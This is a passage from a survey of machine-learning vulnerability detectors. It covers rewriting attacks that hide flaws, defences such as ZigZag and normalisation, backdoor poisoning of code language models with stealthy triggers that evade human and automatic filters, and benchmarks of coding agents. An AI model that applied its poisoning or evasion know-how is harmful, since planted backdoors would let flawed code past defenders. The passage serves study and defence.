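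It is unclear whether Duan and colleagues used Juliet or Devign. Their training, validation and test sets have 21,854, 2,732 and 2,732 functions. Devign has about 27,000 functions in all, and Rath and colleagues also give 21,854 as the size of its training set. An accuracy of 64% is typical of Devign as well, while other teams' detectors were nearly perfect on Juliet. However, Devign's isolated functions would be hard to run in the way that Duan and colleagues describe, so the team may have used Juliet after all.

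### What a high success rate can hide

Many attack studies count an attack as a success if it changes a detector's correct answer, whether from vulnerable to harmless or from harmless to vulnerable. If a detector calls all unfamiliar code vulnerable, an attack that makes code look unfamiliar would turn every harmless function into a false alarm and hide no flaws. With equal numbers of harmless and vulnerable functions, the attack would have a 50% success rate but be useless to someone trying to hide a flaw.

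HogVul's main results combine vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem and ran a separate test on vulnerable functions only. They report that the false-negative rate rose in every setting, with notable increases in four. Strike's results are easier to interpret because Duan and colleagues list the two classes separately.

An attack also looks better when its target is weak. If half the functions in a test set are vulnerable, a detector with 64% accuracy does no better than one that classifies 28% of the functions reliably and guesses at random on the rest. Such a detector would get 36% of the functions right by luck, which is more than half of its correct answers. An attack that starts from correct answers would then often be overturning lucky guesses. HogVul's results fit this pattern, since all three of its targets were easiest to mislead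 on Devign, where Risse and Böhme found an average accuracy of about 66% for similar detectors. A 99% success rate against such a detector doesn't mean that a much better one would be as easy to mislead.

The published attacks also assume conditions that favor the attacker. Duan and colleagues describe their work as offline testing rather than an attack on a real service, partly because their search uses the correct label. Attackers who plant a flaw already know the label, so this assumption matters little for evasion. The detector's scores are harder to get. An attacker without them could prepare the code on a similar public detector and hope it also fools the target, but the success rates above come from attacks on the same detector that supplied the scores.

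### Whether an attacker needs to rewrite anything

Larger models don't seem immune to rewriting. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) evaluated 18 models, from code language models with 125 million parameters to GPT-5 Mini, and report that most lost some performance when code was rewritten without changing its behavior. Most still performed fairly well when placeholders replaced the names in the code. This is consistent with Strike's dependence on renaming, because Strike searches for the names that most mislead a detector, while placeholders are the same for every function.

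The same study suggests that many attackers wouldn't need to rewrite code to evade a detector. Li and colleagues trained five small models on PrimeVul functions, 3% of them vulnerable, and tested the models on newer code containing 646 vulnerable functions. The models missed 96% to 98% of these before any rewriting, so rewriting could have hidden only the remaining 2% to 4%.

Training on equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions produced more sensitive detectors, which missed 39% to 49% of the same flaws. Attackers have more reason to evade these detectors. However, they also flagged 17% to 26% of the harmless functions, and only 6% to 8% of their alarms were correct. A reviewer who has seen so many false alarms may not look closely at the next one, so even a flaw that the detector flags has a fair chance of being missed.

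An attacker with a copy of the detector can also write several flawed functions, submit each one once, and plant one that the detector doesn't flag. If the detector misses 40% of flaws and the results are independent, at least one of three functions would go unflagged about 78% of the time. This takes far less work than making 1,500 queries for one function.

Evasion would matter more if detectors became good enough for people to rely on a clean result. Text inside the code can also mislead language models that review it. But none of the rewriting attacks above hides a flaw from a fuzzer, because a rewritten `save_name` still overflows when the program runs.

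## Attempts to make detectors robust

Training a detector on rewritten code makes it much harder to fool with the same kind of rewriting, but most of the benefit disappears when the test uses a different kind. Replacing names with placeholders blocks renaming attacks completely but does not protect against other changes. Most published tests use a fixed list of rewrites, so they are weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

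### Training on rewritten code

The simplest defence, called data augmentation, is to add rewritten functions to the training data with the same labels as the originals. For the flawed `save_name`, this might mean adding one version with different variable names and another with its code split in two, both labelled vulnerable.

Adversarial training, in the strict sense, searches during training for the rewriting that misleads the current detector most, and trains on that:

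$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{t \in T} \; L\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with parameters $\theta$, $T$ is the set of allowed transformations, and $L$ measures how far the score is from the label $y$. The inner search takes a lot of computation for code, since an attack like Strike can need over a thousand queries for one function. Papers on vulnerability detection often use the term "adversarial training" for training on a fixed set of rewritten programs, without any search.

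### How ZigZag trains a detector

Li and colleagues, who hid flaws from SySeVR with the Tigress tool, argue that augmentation leaves many samples close to the detector's decision boundary, where a small change can tip the verdict. Their defence, ZigZag, splits the detector into a feature generator $F$, which turns a piece of code into a list of numbers, and two classifiers, which each turn those numbers into a score, $c_1$ or $c_2$. Training then goes as follows:

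1. Train $F$ and both classifiers on the original samples $X$ in the ordinary way. The classifiers have the same design but different starting values.
2. Keep $F$ fixed and train the classifiers. They must still label the original samples correctly, but must disagree as much as possible on the "hard" rewritten samples $X''$, which at least one of them gets wrong. With $L_c(X)$ as the error on the original samples, this means

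$$\min_{C_1, C_2} \; L_c(X) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in X''}\, \big|c_1(x) - c_2(x)\big|$$

3. Keep the classifiers fixed and train $F$ on all rewritten samples $X'$, so that the two scores move together:

$$\min_{F} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X'}\, \big|c_1(x) - c_2(x)\big|$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For SySeVR, Li and colleagues did this eight times.

Suppose the two classifiers give a rewritten `save_name` scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Step 2 might push the scores to 0.9 and 0.1, which shows that the sample's features depend on how the code is written. Step 3 then adjusts the features until both classifiers give similar scores. An attacker would now have to get the function past two classifiers with different boundaries.

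Step 3 rewards matching scores for the original and rewritten code, whether or not those scores are correct. For the flawed function, two scores of 0.1 would satisfy it as well as two scores of 0.9. Only the requirement to classify the original samples correctly moves both scores towards the right answer, so the method relies on rewritten code ending up near its original in the feature space.

In the experiment, it mostly did. The defender could train on three of the eight Tigress transformations, and the test used all eight and the unaltered programs.

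| SySeVR | Flaws missed, original code | Flaws missed, original and rewritten code | False-positive rate, original code | False-positive rate, original and rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.9% | 68.1% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Rewritten programs added | – | about 32% | – | about 16% |
| ZigZag | 10.9% | 19.2% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Adding the rewritten programs accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop in missed flaws. The two classifiers accounted for the rest, but they raised training time from 4.7 hours to 11.5. On original code, SySeVR did only slightly worse, while the LSTM that works on whole functions went from missing 12.0% of flaws to missing 16.5%.

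ZigZag also seemed to work against transformations that were not used in training. SySeVR, trained with ZigZag, missed 21% of flaws under the five new transformations and 18% under the three used in training. But all eight come from Tigress, which also replaced arrays with pointers when it split a function in two. If its other transformations have similar side effects, the detector had already trained on part of every "unknown" one.

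The results on real software are weaker. Rewriting the code had hidden 19 flaws in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL from SySeVR. The ZigZag version found each of them in at least one rewritten form, but it missed 12 of them under at least one other transformation. An attacker who could try every transformation would therefore still get those 12 past the detector.

### Training on one transformation and testing on another

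Risse and Böhme tested whether augmentation teaches a detector to ignore irrelevant changes in general or only the particular change it trained on. They used the same six code language models as in their paired test, and 11 transformations. Some rename the function or its parameters, some reorder the parameters, and others add comments, white space or code that never runs. One moves the function's code into a separate function, and the last picks one of the other ten at random for each function.

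Let $s(A, B)$ be the score of a detector trained on $A$ and tested on $B$, with training set $Tr$ and test set $Te$. For each transformation $t_k$, the algorithm measures three changes from the ordinary score $s(Tr, Te)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{test only:} \quad & s(Tr,\, t_k(Te)) - s(Tr, Te) \\
\text{same transformation:} \quad & s(t_k(Tr),\, t_k(Te)) - s(Tr, Te) \\
\text{different transformation:} \quad & s(t_k(Tr),\, t_j(Te)) - s(Tr, Te), \quad j \neq k
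\end{aligned}$$

It then averages each change over all transformations, or over all 110 ordered pairs in the third case. A detector that had learned to find the flaw would do about equally well in the second and third cases, because neither $t_k$ nor $t_j$ changes the flaw. A detector that had only learned to skip inserted comments would recover in the second case but fail in the third, when the test adds an unused function instead.

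| Average change in score | Devign (accuracy) | VulDeePecker data (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation in the test only | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Same transformation in training and test | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Different transformations in training and test | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Risse and Böhme calculated that training on the same transformation restored 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on the VulDeePecker data. Training on a different transformation made the loss larger on average, by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on the VulDeePecker data. These two increases seem worse than the results in the table because they are averages of each detector's relative change. On the VulDeePecker data, for example, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points, and GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better after training on a different transformation.

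The design also puts augmentation at a disadvantage. The algorithm, as written, replaces the original functions in the training set with the rewritten ones, whereas ZigZag keeps both. A detector trained only on functions with an added comment may come to expect that comment, so in the test it faces both a missing comment and an unfamiliar change. This could explain why augmentation scored lower than ordinary training.

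When Risse and Böhme instead applied a random transformation to each training function, excluding the one used in the test, the detectors recovered part of the lost accuracy on Devign. Training on varied transformations therefore helps, but some of the ten are similar (several add comments), so the detectors had sometimes trained on transformations much like the one in the test. ZigZag's good results on "unknown" transformations probably have a similar explanation.

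### Putting code into a standard form

Normalisation rewrites every function into a standard form before the detector receives it. A normaliser $n$ might delete comments, tidy the layout and replace the programmer's names with placeholders. If it turns every renamed version of a function into the same text, then for any renaming $t$

$$f(n(t(x))) = f(n(x))$$

and the detector $f$ must give the same answer whatever names the attacker picks. Augmentation can't guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the changes that the normaliser undoes. Even a placeholder scheme that numbers names in order of appearance can give a different result if the attacker reorders the parameters.

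Normalisation also discards information. A variable name such as `length` or `is_admin` hints at what the code should do, and a detector could legitimately use that hint. In a master's thesis from Porto, *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Gonçalves (2025) measured how much the defence harms detection. He started from a version of the language model LLaMA 3.2 with 1.23 billion parameters, already fine-tuned as a detector. He took 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, from a cleaned edition of DiverseVul and kept a tenth for testing. The attack combined renaming with unused code, rewritten loops, swapped operators and equivalent constants.

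| Detector and test code | Accuracy | F1, averaged over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, unattacked code | 66% | 66% |
| Original detector, attacked code | 60% | 59% |
| After training on attacked code, attacked code | 65% | 65% |
| The same with names normalised | 64% | 63% |

Normalisation lowered F1 on attacked code by two points, which could be chance with about 1,000 test functions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of losing the names. The 66% in the top row is also a result on code with normalised names, the form the original detector was trained on. The later training used functions with only half their variable names replaced, so the final detector was tested on a form of code it had partly unlearned. Training it on fully normalised attacked code might have prevented the drop.

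Gonçalves used the same transformations for training and testing, so the detector's recovery from 59% to 65% matches the favourable case in Risse and Böhme's experiment. He didn't report how the retrained detector performs on unattacked code. Even after retraining, it misclassified the most heavily rewritten functions in up to 60% of cases.

Normalisation can backfire if it differs between training and use. In their 2025 evaluation of 18 models, Li and colleagues (a different team from ZigZag's) trained each model with its usual layout rules and tested it with others. Deleting line breaks, most of which a C compiler ignores, cut the score of PDBERT, a code language model, by about 6.9%. For the related task of recognising similar compiled programs, *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) likewise found that robustness depends heavily on the whole training pipeline, including how it prepares the code.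 Normalisation also has to cover the pattern the attacker uses. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports "very limited success" from enforcing a single coding style against backdoors.

### Averaging out a known shortcut

Deleting names removes useful names along with misleading ones. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) tried to cancel the influence of names without changing the code. They first had to show that names mislead detectors. Random renaming barely did, but renaming with names common in the training functions of the opposite class did. They also inserted calls to library functions typical of the opposite class, placed so that they never run. The table gives CodeBERT's F1.

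| Change to the test functions | Devign | BigVul |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
| Random variable names | 61% | 32% |
| Variable names typical of the opposite class | 52% | 21% |
| Unexecuted calls typical of the opposite class | 52% | 10% |
| Both | 33% | 6% |

A detector can pass a test that uses random renaming and still depend on names. This may be why renaming did little harm in Risse and Böhme's experiment but a lot in Strike, which searches for the most misleading names.

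The defence, CausalVul, borrows a method from causal statistics called backdoor adjustment, which has nothing to do with backdoors planted in a model. To estimate how the code $x$ affects the label $y$ without the influence of a shortcut $z$, such as the variable names, it averages over all values the shortcut could have:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

Rahman and colleagues train a second representation to capture the shortcut. When they test a function, they combine its main representation with the shortcut representations of many different examples and average the results. The function's own names should then have little effect on the prediction, if the second representation has captured most of their influence.

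CausalVul reportedly improved performance by 7% on Devign and 6% on BigVul, and by up to 62% and 100%, respectively, on the altered test functions. The gains on ordinary test functions are encouraging, since many defences lower those scores. The 100% gain is less impressive than it sounds, because doubling an F1 of 6% or 10% still leaves a poor detector.

The main limitation is that someone has to think of a shortcut before a detector can be trained against it. Rahman and colleagues chose variable names and library calls, built a test around each, and then trained against them. Risse and Böhme object that Rahman and colleagues didn't test the method on transformations it had not been prepared for. Averaging out library calls is also a problem, because an unchecked `strcpy` is sometimes the flaw.

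### Letting program analysis remove the distraction

A detector could avoid some of these problems if a static analysis first removed everything irrelevant to a possible flaw. *LLMxCPG*, which classifies slices with a large language model, includes a test of this idea. Its designers took one transformation from each of four categories in Risse and Böhme's list. Removing comments had no effect, since the slices never contain any. On FormAI, a set of C programs written by language models, the other three hardly mattered either, and F1 stayed between 80% and 82%. The results on real code were mixed:

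| Change | PrimeVul F1 | PrimeVul accuracy | SVEN F1 | SVEN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 72.5% | 70.5% | 60.2% |
| Parameters renamed | 64.4% | 73.8% | 61.4% | 55.5% |
| Unexecuted code inserted | 49.1% | 66.5% | 62.8% | 62.2% |
| Code moved into a separate function | 67.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 62.2% |

Accuracy is a better measure than F1 here because the transformations changed how readily the detector flags code, and both test sets contain equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions. Moving code into a separate function raised F1 on PrimeVul, even though the detector went from flagging none of the harmless functions to flagging about a third of them. Adding unexecuted code lowered F1 on SVEN but raised accuracy. Renaming lowered accuracy on SVEN, and the other two changes lowered it on PrimeVul.

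Inserting unexecuted code lowered recall on the PrimeVul sample from 45% to 32.5%, but the sample has only 80 functions, so the drop amounts to five more missed flaws. The designers conclude that the detector is robust, which the results on FormAI support much better than those on the other two datasets. They ran no other detector through the same test, so the test can't show that slicing improved robustness.

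A bigger problem is that, as the paper describes it, each change was applied to the finished slices, whereas an attacker would change the program before the analysis runs. The experiment doesn't test how this would affect detection. It could help the defender, because a good slicer should drop unexecuted code unrelated to the flaw. It could also help the attacker, because LLMxCPG relies on a language model to write the search for suspicious paths, and unfamiliar code might make that search miss the flaw.

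Analyzing a program's structure is not enough to make a detector robust. Dead code did not affect DeepDFA, because the detector tracks only assignments, but the NatGVD attack misled several graph networks by rewriting loops and conditions.

### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test should use kinds of transformation that the detector has not seen before. Training on three Tigress options and testing on a fourth is a weak version of this. A stronger version might train on renaming and unused code, then test on loops restructured by a different tool. Changes that programmers make in practice are a good source of test transformations. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) compares six standard synthetic transformations with others mined from real development work. The synthetic ones cut the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, running as an agent in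 OpenAI's Codex tool, from 63.3% to 49.7%, and the mined ones cut it to 36.8%. Trained classifiers might react differently, but a defence tested only on the usual synthetic transformations could look better than it is. Tests should also combine transformations, because some that are weak alone become effective together.

The test should also let the attacker respond to the defence. An attacker who knows that a normaliser replaces all names will restructure the code instead of renaming anything. Against ZigZag, the attacker would use a copy of the defended detector to search for a version of the code that gets past both classifiers. Attacks prepared for the undefended SySeVR don't measure how hard this search is. Gonçalves acknowledges this gap in his own work and suggests adding a search for the most effective changes.

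Measured robustness also depends on how researchers count successes. Averaging results over transformations assumes that the attacker picks one without knowing which will work. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) is stricter for harmless functions, counting a verdict as stable only if no attack in the set changes it. Applying the same rule to vulnerable functions would show how many flaws an attacker could hide with several attempts.

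Finally, researchers should report missed flaws and false alarms on unaltered code, before and after adding the defence. A detector that flags every function is useless, but it is robust against evasion because no rewriting can make it miss a flaw. If a paper reports only the attack's success rate, a defence can similarly look robust merely because it raises more alarms. Setting the defended and undefended detectors to the same false-positive rate on ordinary code, as Ding and colleagues do when they compare models, would prevent this.

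## Attacks through the training data

An attacker who alters about a hundred functions in the training data can be able to plant a backdoor in a detector, which then misses nearly every flaw that carries the attacker's chosen pattern. In the published experiments, the backdoor hardly changed the detectors' ordinary accuracy, so a normal test wouldn't reveal it. Filters often find conspicuous patterns, but they miss most patterns that look like an unusual programming style. However, these experiments let the attacker choose the labels, which would be hard in practice.

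### Ways into the training data

An attacker can get code into a detector's training data by publishing a repository, proposing a change to a project or posting code on a forum. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues add that an attacker can inflate a repository's stars and forks so that others are more likely to use its code.

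Many detectors also start from a pre-trained model that someone else has uploaded, and developers can't tell from its parameters what data it was trained on. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers from the company Mithril Security showed in July 2023 that an attacker could exploit this, by uploading a tampered language model called PoisonGPT to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

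An attacker who only wants to make a detector worse can add wrong examples of any kind to its training data, but the people who train the detector would notice a large drop in accuracy. A backdoor is more useful for getting a flaw past the detector, because it takes effect only when the code contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker.

The attacker can also plant the backdoor in a pre-trained model and hope that it survives when others fine-tune the model as a detector. It may well survive, because the fine-tuning data will rarely contain the trigger, so the network isn't trained to ignore it. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes research on backdoors in language models that persist through later fine-tuning, but presents the fine-tuning data as the easier target. There is little evidence for code models, and Yang and colleagues list only one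 paper on tampering at the pre-training stage.

### What a backdoor has to do

Let $f$ be a detector trained on the poisoned data and $f_0$ the same detector trained on clean data. The trigger operation $T$ adds the attacker's pattern to a function without changing its behaviour, so any flaw stays in place. The attacker wants

$$\Pr[f(x) = y] \approx \Pr[f_0(x) = y]$$

$$\Pr[f(T(x)) = \text{harmless} \mid y = \text{vulnerable}] \ge \tau$$

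with $\tau$ close to 1. The first line says that the detector treats ordinary code as before, and the second that it clears flawed code with the trigger. The probability in the second line is the attack's success rate.

For `save_name`, $T$ might insert a condition that can never be true. The attacker applies $T$ to several flawed training functions and labels them harmless. The network then learns to associate the inserted pattern with the label "harmless", as it would learn any other shortcut. An evasion attack may need hundreds of queries for one function, but an attacker with a backdoor needs none because they already know which pattern will work.

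### Experiments on detectors

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, asked how few altered functions an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They altered 21 to 109 of Devign's 21,854 training functions (0.1% to 0.5%), then trained CodeBERT on the full set. In some runs they picked the functions to alter at random. In others they first trained a copy of the detector and picked the functions on which the trigger changed its output most.

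The table shows how often the detector marked flawed functions containing the trigger as safe. The first results column is for a detector trained on clean data.

| Trigger | No poisoning | 0.1%, random | 0.1%, selected | 0.5%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that is never true | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 92.9% |
| Unused statement, different each time | 55.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 90.3% |
| Assertion that is always true | 50.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 98.3% |
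| New function name | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| Number rewritten as a calculation | 58.1% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 84.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary code stayed within 0.6 points of the clean detector's 63.1%.

The success rates overstate what the attacker gains, because this detector is weak and would have missed more than half of these flaws anyway. The following estimates assume that the poisoned detector still misses every flaw the clean one missed. With 109 altered functions, the never-true condition hides about 84% of the flaws that the clean detector would have caught. With 21 randomly chosen functions it hides only 9%, and careful selection raises this to 32%. The function name is much more effective, hiding about 70% with 21 randomly chosen functions. Results at 0.1% varied by several percentage points from run to run, so small differences between triggers mean little.

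Ye and colleagues tested whether triggers could be made less conspicuous. They replaced common ways of writing code with rare but valid ones, such as an unusual form of `for` loop, and compared these triggers with three older kinds. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) introduced one of the older attacks, AFRAIDOOR, which adapts the trigger to each function. The success rates and accuracies below are for CodeBERT on Devign, where the clean detector's accuracy was 63.6%. The last two columns give the share of poisoned examples that two groups of people found, and the average share that four automatic filters found with two other models, CodeT5 and StarCoder.

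| Trigger | Success, 1% poisoned | Success, 5% poisoned | Accuracy, 5% poisoned | Found by people | Found by filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused code | 99.8% | 99.7% | 63.1% | 92%, 100% | 52%, 62% |
| Marked names | 99.7% | 100% | 63.6% | 50%, 67% | 64%, 54% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 88.4% | 100% | 62.8% | 58%, 75% | 66%, 58% |
| Rare style | 70.5% | 93.2% | 63.1% | 42%, 50% | 18%, 21% |

The rare styles are less effective but much harder to find. The 20 people in the study had computer science backgrounds, knew they were looking for backdoors, and decided by majority vote in groups of ten. A maintainer reviewing an ordinary contribution has none of these advantages and would probably notice fewer backdoors.

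Some of the paper's numbers should be read with caution. At 1% poisoning, the success rate for the same loop trigger ranges from 59% to 86% across its tables. The paper also lists a success rate of 0% without poisoning for CodeT5 and StarCoder. The 0% is presumably a placeholder, since detectors with an accuracy of about 61% miss many flaws even without poisoning.

### Who controls the labels

In both experiments the attacker sets the code and its label, but a contributor to an open-source project controls only the code, and the people who build the dataset decide the labels. Under BigVul's labelling rule, an unreported flaw could still be labelled "harmless" if a fixing commit changed another function in the same file. The attacker would need this to happen dozens of times with the same trigger, without anyone reporting the flaws. Altering a copy of a finished dataset that others download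 would be simpler.

Research on poisoning has mostly dealt with other tasks, and in some of those the attacker doesn't need to get separate labels into the training data. A code completion model learns to continue the text it trains on, so someone who publishes insecure code also supplies the output the model learns to produce. Schuster and colleagues poisoned such models so that they suggested insecure code, and Yang and colleagues report that the attack had success rates of up to 100% for GPT-2. This supports the idea that networks readily learn to associate a pattern with an output, but it doesn't show that an attacker could get the labels needed to poison a detector.

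Results on the other tasks also suggest that a larger dataset may not offer much protection. *Double Backdoored* (2024) reports success rates of 76% to 86% against models that write code, with only 81 poisoned samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) concludes that, for general language models, the number of poisoned samples needed hardly grows with the size of the model or its training data. If this held for detectors, the 109 functions that sufficed on Devign would also suffice on BigVul, where they would make up less than 0.06% of the data. Nobody seems to have tested this on vulnerability datasets, and Lee and colleagues used only one size of training set.

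### Filtering the training data

The usual filters look for outliers in the network's internal representations. For the spectral signature test, the defender trains a detector on the suspect data and records a vector $h_i$ for each function. With $\bar h$ as the average vector and $v$ as the direction in which the vectors vary most, each function gets the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h) \cdot v\big)^2$$

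The defender removes the functions with the highest scores and retrains the model on the rest. This works if the trigger dominates the representation of poisoned functions and pushes them far out along $v$. Activation clustering relies on a similar idea. It sorts the vectors into groups, in the hope that the poisoned functions end up in a group of their own.

Both tests are likely to get worse as poisoning gets rarer, because a few dozen poisoned functions have little influence on the direction of greatest variation. Functions poisoned with rare styles are hard to detect even at 10% poisoning. With CodeT5, activation clustering flagged 16% of them and 23% of the clean functions, which is worse than picking at random.

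For CodeT5, the four filters removed an average of 18% of the poisoned functions and 9% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 functions, 100 of them poisoned, such a filter would remove 18 poisoned functions and about 79 clean ones. The remaining data would still be about 9% poisoned.

Even a good filter may leave enough poisoned data for an attack to succeed. If an attacker poisons 5% of Devign and a filter finds four fifths of the poisoned samples, about 1% of the dataset is still poisoned. At that level, attacks using unused code succeeded in 99.8% of cases. A filter's detection rate is therefore of little use unless researchers also train a new detector on the filtered data and measure the attack again.

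The spectral test's results also depend on the setup. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* reports that AFRAIDOOR kept a high success rate after the test had cleaned the data. Ye and colleagues found that the test caught 82% of AFRAIDOOR's examples with CodeT5 but only 44% with StarCoder. They had an interest in showing that older attacks are easy to catch, but the difference between the two models suggests that a filter tested on one model may fail on another.

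### Searching for the trigger

A defender can also look for the trigger. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods tried on defect detection. One involves hiding each part of the input in turn and checking how the model's output changes. If `save_name` scores 0.05 with a pointless condition and 0.62 without it, the condition is suspicious. Another, trigger inversion, starts from the finished model and searches for a pattern that changes its output on many functions.

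Defences that search code for triggers are suited to triggers that sit in one place. *CodePurify* (2024) describes a defence that cleans the code before the model classifies it. Across defect detection and two other tasks, it cut average attack success rates from 99–100% to between 2% and 44%. The four attacks tested inserted unused code or changed names, and a trigger spread over every loop in a function would probably be harder to isolate.

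Trigger inversion can also find shortcuts that a vulnerability detector learned without any poisoning. For example, it could find the unexecuted library calls that misled Rahman and colleagues' unpoisoned CodeBERT, and the defender couldn't easily tell whether someone had planted the shortcut.

Rewriting all training code in a standard style removes the trigger only if the standard covers it. At 5% poisoning, Ye and colleagues' loop trigger succeeded in 89% of cases. Imposing a different form of `for` loop cut this to 7%, while a rule that covered other loop habits left it at 89%. They also report that imposing the trigger's own style raised success to 99%. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that a trigger works poorly when it is common in clean code, since imposing that style would put the trigger in every clean function.

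Language models can rewrite code without being given a list of styles. Ten of them removed 93% to 100% of the unused-code triggers but only 48% to 77% of the rare styles. Ye and colleagues consider this rewriting too expensive for datasets with millions of samples.

Retraining on trusted data would avoid the search, but the defender must first have such data. An attacker who wants to hide flaws adds flawed code labeled "harmless". The label audits of BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul didn't check code with that label.

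### What an attacker adds to ordinary label errors

A large share of the labels in these datasets is already wrong, so it may seem odd that another hundred errors could matter. They matter because they all involve the same pattern. Suppose $m$ poisoned functions contain the trigger, along with $c$ clean functions that contain it by chance, and a share $v$ of the clean ones is vulnerable. Among all training functions with the trigger, the share labelled harmless is

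$$\frac{m + (1-v)\,c}{m + c}$$

With 109 poisoned functions, ten clean ones and $v = 1/2$, 96% of the functions containing the trigger are labelled harmless, so the trigger predicts that label better than almost anything else in the data. If the trigger occurs in 13,000 clean functions instead, the share is 50.4% and the network learns almost nothing from it. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that the attack's average success rate fell below 50% when 60% of the clean functions contained the trigger. Accidental errors scattered over thousands of unrelated functions also create no strong association with any one pattern.

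Accidental errors can still follow a pattern. A network trained on SARD's repairs with conditions such as `if(5!=5)` learns much the same association as one trained on Lee and colleagues' never-true condition. An attacker who finds a shortcut like this can exploit it without poisoning the data.

Noisy labels also make poisoning harder to notice. An auditor who finds a flawed function labelled harmless will probably assume it is an ordinary mistake, and if a detector is only 63% accurate, a drop of half a percentage point is unlikely to be investigated. But, as with evasion, the attacker gains little if the detector already misses most flaws.

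### Whether it has happened

None of these studies documents a real backdoor attack on a vulnerability detector in use. PoisonGPT was a researchers' demonstration with a language model, and Lee and colleagues kept their poisoned data and models offline. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has taken place, because a backdoored detector passes ordinary tests and a flaw it lets through looks like any other missed flaw.

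## Tests of language-model agents on whole repositories

An agent can look up code that a function-level classifier never receives. The best agents of autumn 2026 explained about three quarters of the flaws in a set of real code changes, but agents find far fewer when they must search an entire repository. It is still unclear how many false alarms they raise, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program.

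### What an agent does differently

An agent starts with the whole repository and a few tools, so it can find out whether `save_name` is exploitable in this program. It can search for every call to `save_name`, open the files that contain them, and check whether the code cuts names to 15 characters before each call. If it may run code, it can compile the program, enter a 40-character name and watch for a crash. It then reports the flaw's location, an explanation or an input that triggers it.

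An agent can miss flaws because it reads only part of a large project, whereas a classifier scores every function it receives. If the agent doesn't mention a file, it may never have opened it. Reading more files costs more money and fills the model's limited input with irrelevant code. An agent can also take different steps in two runs on the same repository and produce different reports. The model may recall a published flaw from its training data instead of finding it in the code.

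Researchers can't calculate a false-positive rate for an agent searching a whole repository as they would for a classifier, because a repository has no fixed set of harmless samples. They can count how many known flaws the agent finds, but its other reports may be false alarms or real flaws that nobody has recorded.

### How much code the agent has to search

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, tested 27 models on 500 tasks. In each task, the agent received only a repository from just before a security fix and a general CWE description of one type of flaw. It could use 15 read-only commands and had to name the files that contained the flaw. The correct answer was the set of source files that the fix changed, and the score was an F1 over files, averaged over all tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.229. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct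 file.

The main task in *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent the title and description of a published security advisory, so it starts with a rough description of the flaw. It must find the place where an attacker's input enters the program, the operation that does the damage, and the path between them. The benchmark has 184 advisories from 23 popular projects. The best agent found seven of the 31 flaws with the longest paths (22.6%). It combined the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenHands, a program that gives a model tools and manages its steps. With Claude Code in place of OpenHands, the same model found only three. These are small numbers, and Ji and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

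Reviewing a change is easier, because the agent can start from the change itself. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a collection of 265 changes that each introduced a flaw into one of nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The agent gets the change, its commit message and the repository, but no description of the flaw, no version history and no web access. Another language model checks whether the agent's report explains the cause of the flaw.

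The labels are more reliable than in most older datasets. For most of the 265 cases, the team ran the same triggering input on three versions of the program and confirmed that the failure appeared with the change and disappeared with the repair. Human reviewers decided the 48 cases that this check couldn't settle.

| Model | Flaws found | First finding correct | Estimated cost per review | Minutes per review |
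|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

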